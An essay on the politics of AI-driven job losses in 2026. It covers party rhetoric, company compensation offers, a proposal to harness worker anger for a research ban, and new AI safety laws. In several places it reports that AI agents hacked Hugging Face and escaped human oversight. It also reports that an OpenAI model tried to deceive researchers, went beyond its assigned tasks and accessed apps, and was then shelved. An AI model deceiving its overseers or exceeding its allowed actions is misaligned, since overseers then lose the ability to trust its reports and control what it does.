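The parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat. Radical-left parties described it as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86% of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally, but mostly favoured investment. Parties in government were more positive about AI than those in opposition, so a party that campaigns against AI might become less hostile once it has to run the economy.

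The radical right's position matters because European voters exposed to robots have tended to move towards it. If people who lose work to AI do the same, they could strengthen parties that want more AI. Those parties might change position if enough of their voters lost jobs, and in the United States Hawley and Steve Bannon already sound more wary of AI. But the study covers only lower houses, so it leaves out senators such as Hawley and Sanders.

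Speeches are also only a rough guide to what becomes law. The data end in April 2026, before New York's moratorium and California's workplace laws, and they cover a period when AI had displaced few workers. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could change the pattern quickly.

### Can the companies buy off a backlash?

AI companies have been more willing than most politicians to discuss compensation. Hall reports that OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a national wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance. Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and help for displaced workers, modelled on an American programme for people who lose jobs to foreign trade.

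Hall doesn't think such offers will prevent a populist backlash. He argues that powerful people rarely hand down lasting social bargains in advance. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from rivals with more radical plans. Displaced workers would also have little reason to accept terms written by the companies that displaced them. Hall compares those terms to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun.

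Finally, Hall expects voters to demand more than they are offered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. Hall expects that if it did, voters would want bans on AI in whole sectors, a right for workers to refuse automation, much higher taxes, and action against the largest AI companies.

He would prefer companies to publish better data on displacement and to make binding commitments to share profits if unemployment passes an agreed level. Such a commitment would be more credible than a policy paper, but it would require proof that AI had caused the job losses, which New York's checkbox has not provided.

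Hall is persuasive about why people might reject the companies' proposals. He is less persuasive when he writes that no bill yet combined warnings of vast displacement with populist measures, because Sanders had already proposed one that quoted those warnings at length and would stop data-centre construction. The British record supports only part of Hall's argument. Popular pressure helped to win shorter factory hours, but it did not win the handloom weavers a minimum wage or compensation.

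### Repression first, reform later?

The British state punished machine-breakers within months but took decades to reform voting and factory hours. In the United States, California and Connecticut passed workplace laws before AI had displaced many people, and California's unions could sponsor bills without risking prison. Governments that have to win elections are likely to respond to workers' grievances sooner than the Parliament of 1812 did.

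Like the Factory Acts, the laws mostly help people who work with the machines, not those the machines replace. California gives employees a human reviewer when AI has judged them, but it gives nothing to graduates who can't get hired because AI does the work. Politicians in the 33 parliaments also mentioned compensation less than any other response.

The comparison with industrial-revolution Britain makes it a little more likely that AI will be delayed in particular places and professions, that people who work with AI will get better conditions, and that those it replaces will get little help or get it late. It also suggests that a permanent national ban on replacing workers with AI is unlikely.

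The British evidence is weak because it comes from one country, where most workers could not vote. A modern legislature might treat a bill like the weavers' wage bill of 1835 differently after sudden layoffs in an election year. Hall expects politicians in a crisis to use whatever ideas are already available, and these now include data-centre moratoria.

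## Would a backlash over jobs make AI safer?

A law that stopped companies from replacing their staff with AI might not make AI less dangerous. AI safety advocates mostly worry that a very capable system could help somebody make a weapon, break into important computer networks or escape human control. It could do any of that without replacing any workers. Some advocates still hope that anger over jobs will give them the political force they lack.

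### What safety advocates want

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote to the U.S. Senate. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter, which asked Congress to:

- have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI
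- require independent evaluations of advanced models and of how companies develop them
- leave states free to pass stricter laws

The coalition based its case on that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and it did not mention jobs.

Other advocates want to pause the development of more capable AI systems. At a San Francisco protest in March 2026, they asked the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if all their rivals did. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, but the real protesters carried signs with slogans like "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

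### Limiting use and limiting training

An AI company trains a model, often uses it internally, and then sells access to it. Most rules about jobs apply only later, when an employer starts using the model. If Congress banned AI from customer service, accounting and legal work, AI companies would lose customers, but they could keep training stronger models and using them in their own research.

Anton Leicht, the policy writer who expected Democrats to campaign against AI over jobs, told the podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that 10% unemployment would definitely bring a deployment pause, which stops people from using existing systems. He doubted that it would bring a development pause. He thought voters would be alarmed that AI was suddenly everywhere, and halting the rollout would address that. But the scenarios that frighten him most involve models that companies use only internally, because thieves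 might steal them or the company might lose control of them.

He gives the Hugging Face incident as an example. TechSpot reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. OpenAI paused some of the work on its research computers in response. A ban on AI in offices would not have prevented the attack.

The table compares what different measures would limit, and whether anybody would have to check that the AI was safe.

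| Measure | Use by employers | Training of stronger models | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in certain jobs | Stops in those jobs | Slows only if companies run short of money | None |
| Data-centre moratorium | Continues with existing systems | Slows as computing power runs short | None |
| Development pause | Continues with existing systems | Stops | Only if restarting depends on them |
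| Tests before release | New models arrive later | Continues | Yes, but perhaps not for internal use |
| Safety evidence before training continues | New models may arrive later | Continues only with the evidence | Yes |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports the last of these measures, arguing that companies should have to document safety before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

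Slowing AI down makes it safer only if somebody uses the extra time well. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems and monitor more of what the models did. If Congress had ordered the same pause to protect jobs, OpenAI could have spent the two weeks on something else.

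### A plan to use job losses

The most developed argument that a backlash over jobs could prevent a catastrophe is in Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025). The paper begins with an earlier proposal by Herman Cappelen and two co-authors to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous research. They argued that preventing small accidents might leave the public complacent.

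Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and a huge one might come too late. A deceptive AI might give no warning at all. They propose relying on job losses instead, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity's survival may depend on a ban on research into powerful AI, either permanent or long enough for safety research to catch up.
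2. Governments will not impose such a ban, or keep enforcing it, without strong public pressure.
3. AI is likely to replace workers in many occupations, possibly faster than they can retrain. Some may not even try, because they expect AI to take the next job too.
4. Rapid job losses could make workers angry and radical, as they did the Luddites.
5. Unions can organise this anger, perhaps with help from small-business owners whom AI also threatens.
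6. Labour movements can coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety organisations, and can press governments to sign and enforce a global ban.
7. Governments would freeze AI at a level where it could not threaten more jobs, which would also protect people from much more powerful systems.

The argument that a backlash over jobs would make AI safer depends on AI displacing people quickly. If displacement were gradual, people would have time to find other work, governments could calm them with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for not learning new skills. So far, displacement looks more gradual, since employers have mostly hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. British hand spinners also lost far more work than the Luddites did, but never formed a comparable movement.

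International action is harder still. Even within England, the Luddites of Nottingham and Yorkshire had different complaints about machines. Modern unions are much better organised, but their members often compete with workers abroad, and a country that refused to join the ban might attract investment.

The workers would then have to demand a ban on AI research as well as use. Sterri and Skjelbred give them a reason to do so. If companies keep building more capable systems, employers will be increasingly tempted to use them, and a ban on use alone will become harder to maintain. A union that accepted this reasoning might support a development pause to protect its members. But unions would need more persuading to support a pause than to support a ban on AI in their members' own workplaces.

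### Should workers feel the pain?

The most contested step is about help for people who lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "measures that soften the costs of automation might prevent mobilisation". Their examples include labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income. They therefore suggest that, in the short run, safety advocates might support faster automation and oppose policies that would slow it or reduce its impact.

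Gingrich's and Margalit's results conflict on whether helping displaced workers prevents a backlash. If Gingrich is right that help makes little difference, withholding it would make these workers poorer without making them much more likely to join a backlash.

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their strategy is at least "ethically dubious", but argue that people generally allow firms to replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. They consider their strategy less objectionable than exploiting accidents, which they think is closer to terrorism.

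This is a better defense of an employer who automates to make a profit than of somebody who opposes unemployment benefits to keep people angry. The plan would also freeze AI before many of its long-run benefits arrive. Some displaced workers could end up like the handloom weavers, who were harmed by the new machines and mostly died before they could share the gains.

### Would the backlash come in time?

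Dangerous systems might arrive before AI had taken enough jobs to start a revolt, because companies can train a powerful model much faster than the rest of the economy can reorganise around it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that the most capable models cost so much that investors will want profits along the way. AI companies would therefore have to sell products that automate work before they could afford to build something that threatened humanity.

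Events in 2026 favour the objection. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model with "critical" cyber capabilities. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. American unemployment was still low, so a dangerous capability arrived well before mass unemployment. This doesn't disprove the reply, because hacking ability is not the same as a threat to human survival.

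The reply is also hard to reconcile with Sterri and Skjelbred's case against a simple ban on use. They reject such a ban partly because investors could keep funding research while waiting for it to end. If investors are that patient, dangerous systems could arrive before widespread automation. If they aren't, a ban on use would cut off much of the research funding, and safety advocates would have less reason to let automation hurt people first.

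### Authoritarian politics and lost trust

Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment could produce a fascist or authoritarian backlash, which would make international cooperation on AI less likely. It could also leave more skilled people willing to use AI to do harm, and raise the risk of war.

Even so, they think trying to slow automation would be worse. Few people would support it before they felt threatened, and research would continue in the meantime. When the restrictions ended, companies would suddenly release much more powerful systems, causing more danger and job losses. They therefore want enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos. Because businesses have adopted AI slowly, they think there may be room to speed up adoption for some time.

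But nobody could stop automation at exactly that point, or decide whom the unemployed would vote for. They might vote for the radical right, as some Europeans exposed to robots did. In Britain, the Swing riots contributed to harsher poor relief.

The strategy could also fail if people found out about it. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that workers would hardly trust safety advocates who had done nothing to prevent automation. They suggest that some advocates speed up automation to cause a backlash while others build alliances with the workers that automation hurts. They leave open whether anyone could coordinate this secretly.

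That seems very unlikely, since they have published the plan. An opponent could quote it against any safety group that approached a union, including groups that reject the plan. Honest advocates would have more trouble working with labour than if nobody had proposed it.

Sterri and Skjelbred fear that a successful labour movement might also ban AI safety research, because that research could eventually allow companies to build the systems that workers want to stop. In their best case, workers learn to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, so that safety improves while AI's capabilities stay frozen.

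### Should safety advocates join labour politics?

Most safety advocates face a less extreme choice. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* set out three options in early 2025, each with its own risks.

| Option | Possible gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Side with threatened workers | Allies who also want to slow AI, and a share in any backlash | Losing politicians who favour technology |
| Side with the AI industry's supporters | Access to the people in power, without having to win a large political fight | Suffering with the industry if voters turn against it |
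| Stay out | Less danger from either side | Too little support for costly measures |

Staying out is also hard to sustain, because if one safety group took sides, politicians might stop believing that the others were neutral.

Advocates had already tried the first option in California, where they sought the support of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The union's support may have helped the bill pass the legislature, so the veto is weak evidence about whether such alliances work.

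Later in 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against trying to build a popular movement. A movement needs simple, fixed demands, but useful safety rules change with the technology. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be unworkable now. People who joined because they worried about jobs or disliked technology companies might also take over the movement. They could celebrate if companies stopped selling their most advanced models, even though companies' internal use of those models might be more dangerous.

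Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First takes the opposite view. He told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who have their own power. A network of pro-AI political groups claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy argues that concerns about jobs, children and data centres can bring hundreds of people to a protest, but rich technology workers' talk of extinction cannot. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI.

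McCoy is more convincing about how to get a law passed, and Leicht about how its contents might go wrong. A large coalition could win a ban on workplace AI that does almost nothing for safety, but a small group of experts may not win anything costly to the industry. Leicht's alternative is a set of narrow groups, each with its own cause. Some could represent workers and would support safety measures that overlapped with workers' interests.

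### An alliance over state laws

In 2026 some AI safety groups joined unions in a letter to Congress, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, led the effort with three other groups, including the AFL-CIO's technology arm. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, a youth group, were among the original 40 signatories. The Future of Life Institute and the charity Oxfam America signed after the letter was sent.

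The groups asked Congress to set basic national protections, focused on workers' rights and livelihoods, and to let states go further. They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better data about jobs. They did not ask for a pause in AI development or for tests of advanced models, although they cited polls showing support for AI safety.

On paper, the safety groups gave more than they got, but both sides wanted to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Unions need states to keep the power to make their own laws so that they can win rules on automated firing in California, and safety groups need the same to protect California's rules on advanced AI. The safety coalition's September letter made the same request, and Public Citizen, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed both.

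Congress has moved in their direction. In July 2026, the original FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, would have set uniform national rules to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. The alliance may have contributed, but so may the summer's incidents.

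### Where the safety laws came from

The table covers the main state laws and federal proposals. The details of the California and New York laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
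|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
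| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these requirements concerns jobs. The state laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a document in May explaining its safety practices, to comply with California's law and a European code. All three federal proposals would go further and let the government block dangerous models.

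The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act also cited catastrophic risk as their reason. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, wanted to protect Americans from such risks while giving developers clear rules. Interest in Congress rose quickly after the summer's incidents. By mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

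The politics of jobs may have helped AI safety indirectly. Hawley had campaigned on AI and layoffs, and Bernie Sanders had proposed a data-centre moratorium mainly because of jobs. By September 2026, both were also promoting safety measures. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, although senators did not expect any of the bills to move soon. Politicians who have already attacked AI companies over jobs may find it easier to attack them over safety.

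The AI industry has more reason to accept safety rules than limits on automation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported all three state laws and wants mandatory national requirements. He describes strong safeguards as part of what "widespread adoption" requires. A company can therefore support safety tests because it hopes they will persuade more employers to use AI, which many threatened workers want to prevent. If safety advocates tied their bills to limits on automation, they might win union support but lose the companies' backing.

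### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's delays in 2026 also had little visible connection with jobs. When it paused some of its training in August, it cited the Hugging Face incident and signs of Astra's hacking ability. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while researchers did smaller tests. However, TechSpot points out that the announcement came just over a week after Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. His pressure may have influenced OpenAI, even though the company did not mention it.

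At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool in October, but its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

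Worry about jobs played no reported part in that decision, though it may have protected some jobs for a while, because OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. Any such protection was brief, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

Cancelling a release does not stop a company from using a model internally or training the next one. OpenAI has added some checks at those stages too. Lehane says Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaved as intended, before more of the company's staff could use it. But OpenAI imposed that rule on itself and could change it.

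AI companies also had their own reasons to want a slower race. In September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so it may prefer a rule that slows all of them.

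A backlash over jobs would probably improve safety most if it helped pass a law that also required safety tests. Sanders's data-centre bill tries to address both jobs and safety, but it requires government approval only for the release of AI products, so it might not cover a model that a company didn't release. To cover the systems that worry Leicht most, Congress would also have to regulate training and internal use, which most workers will never see.
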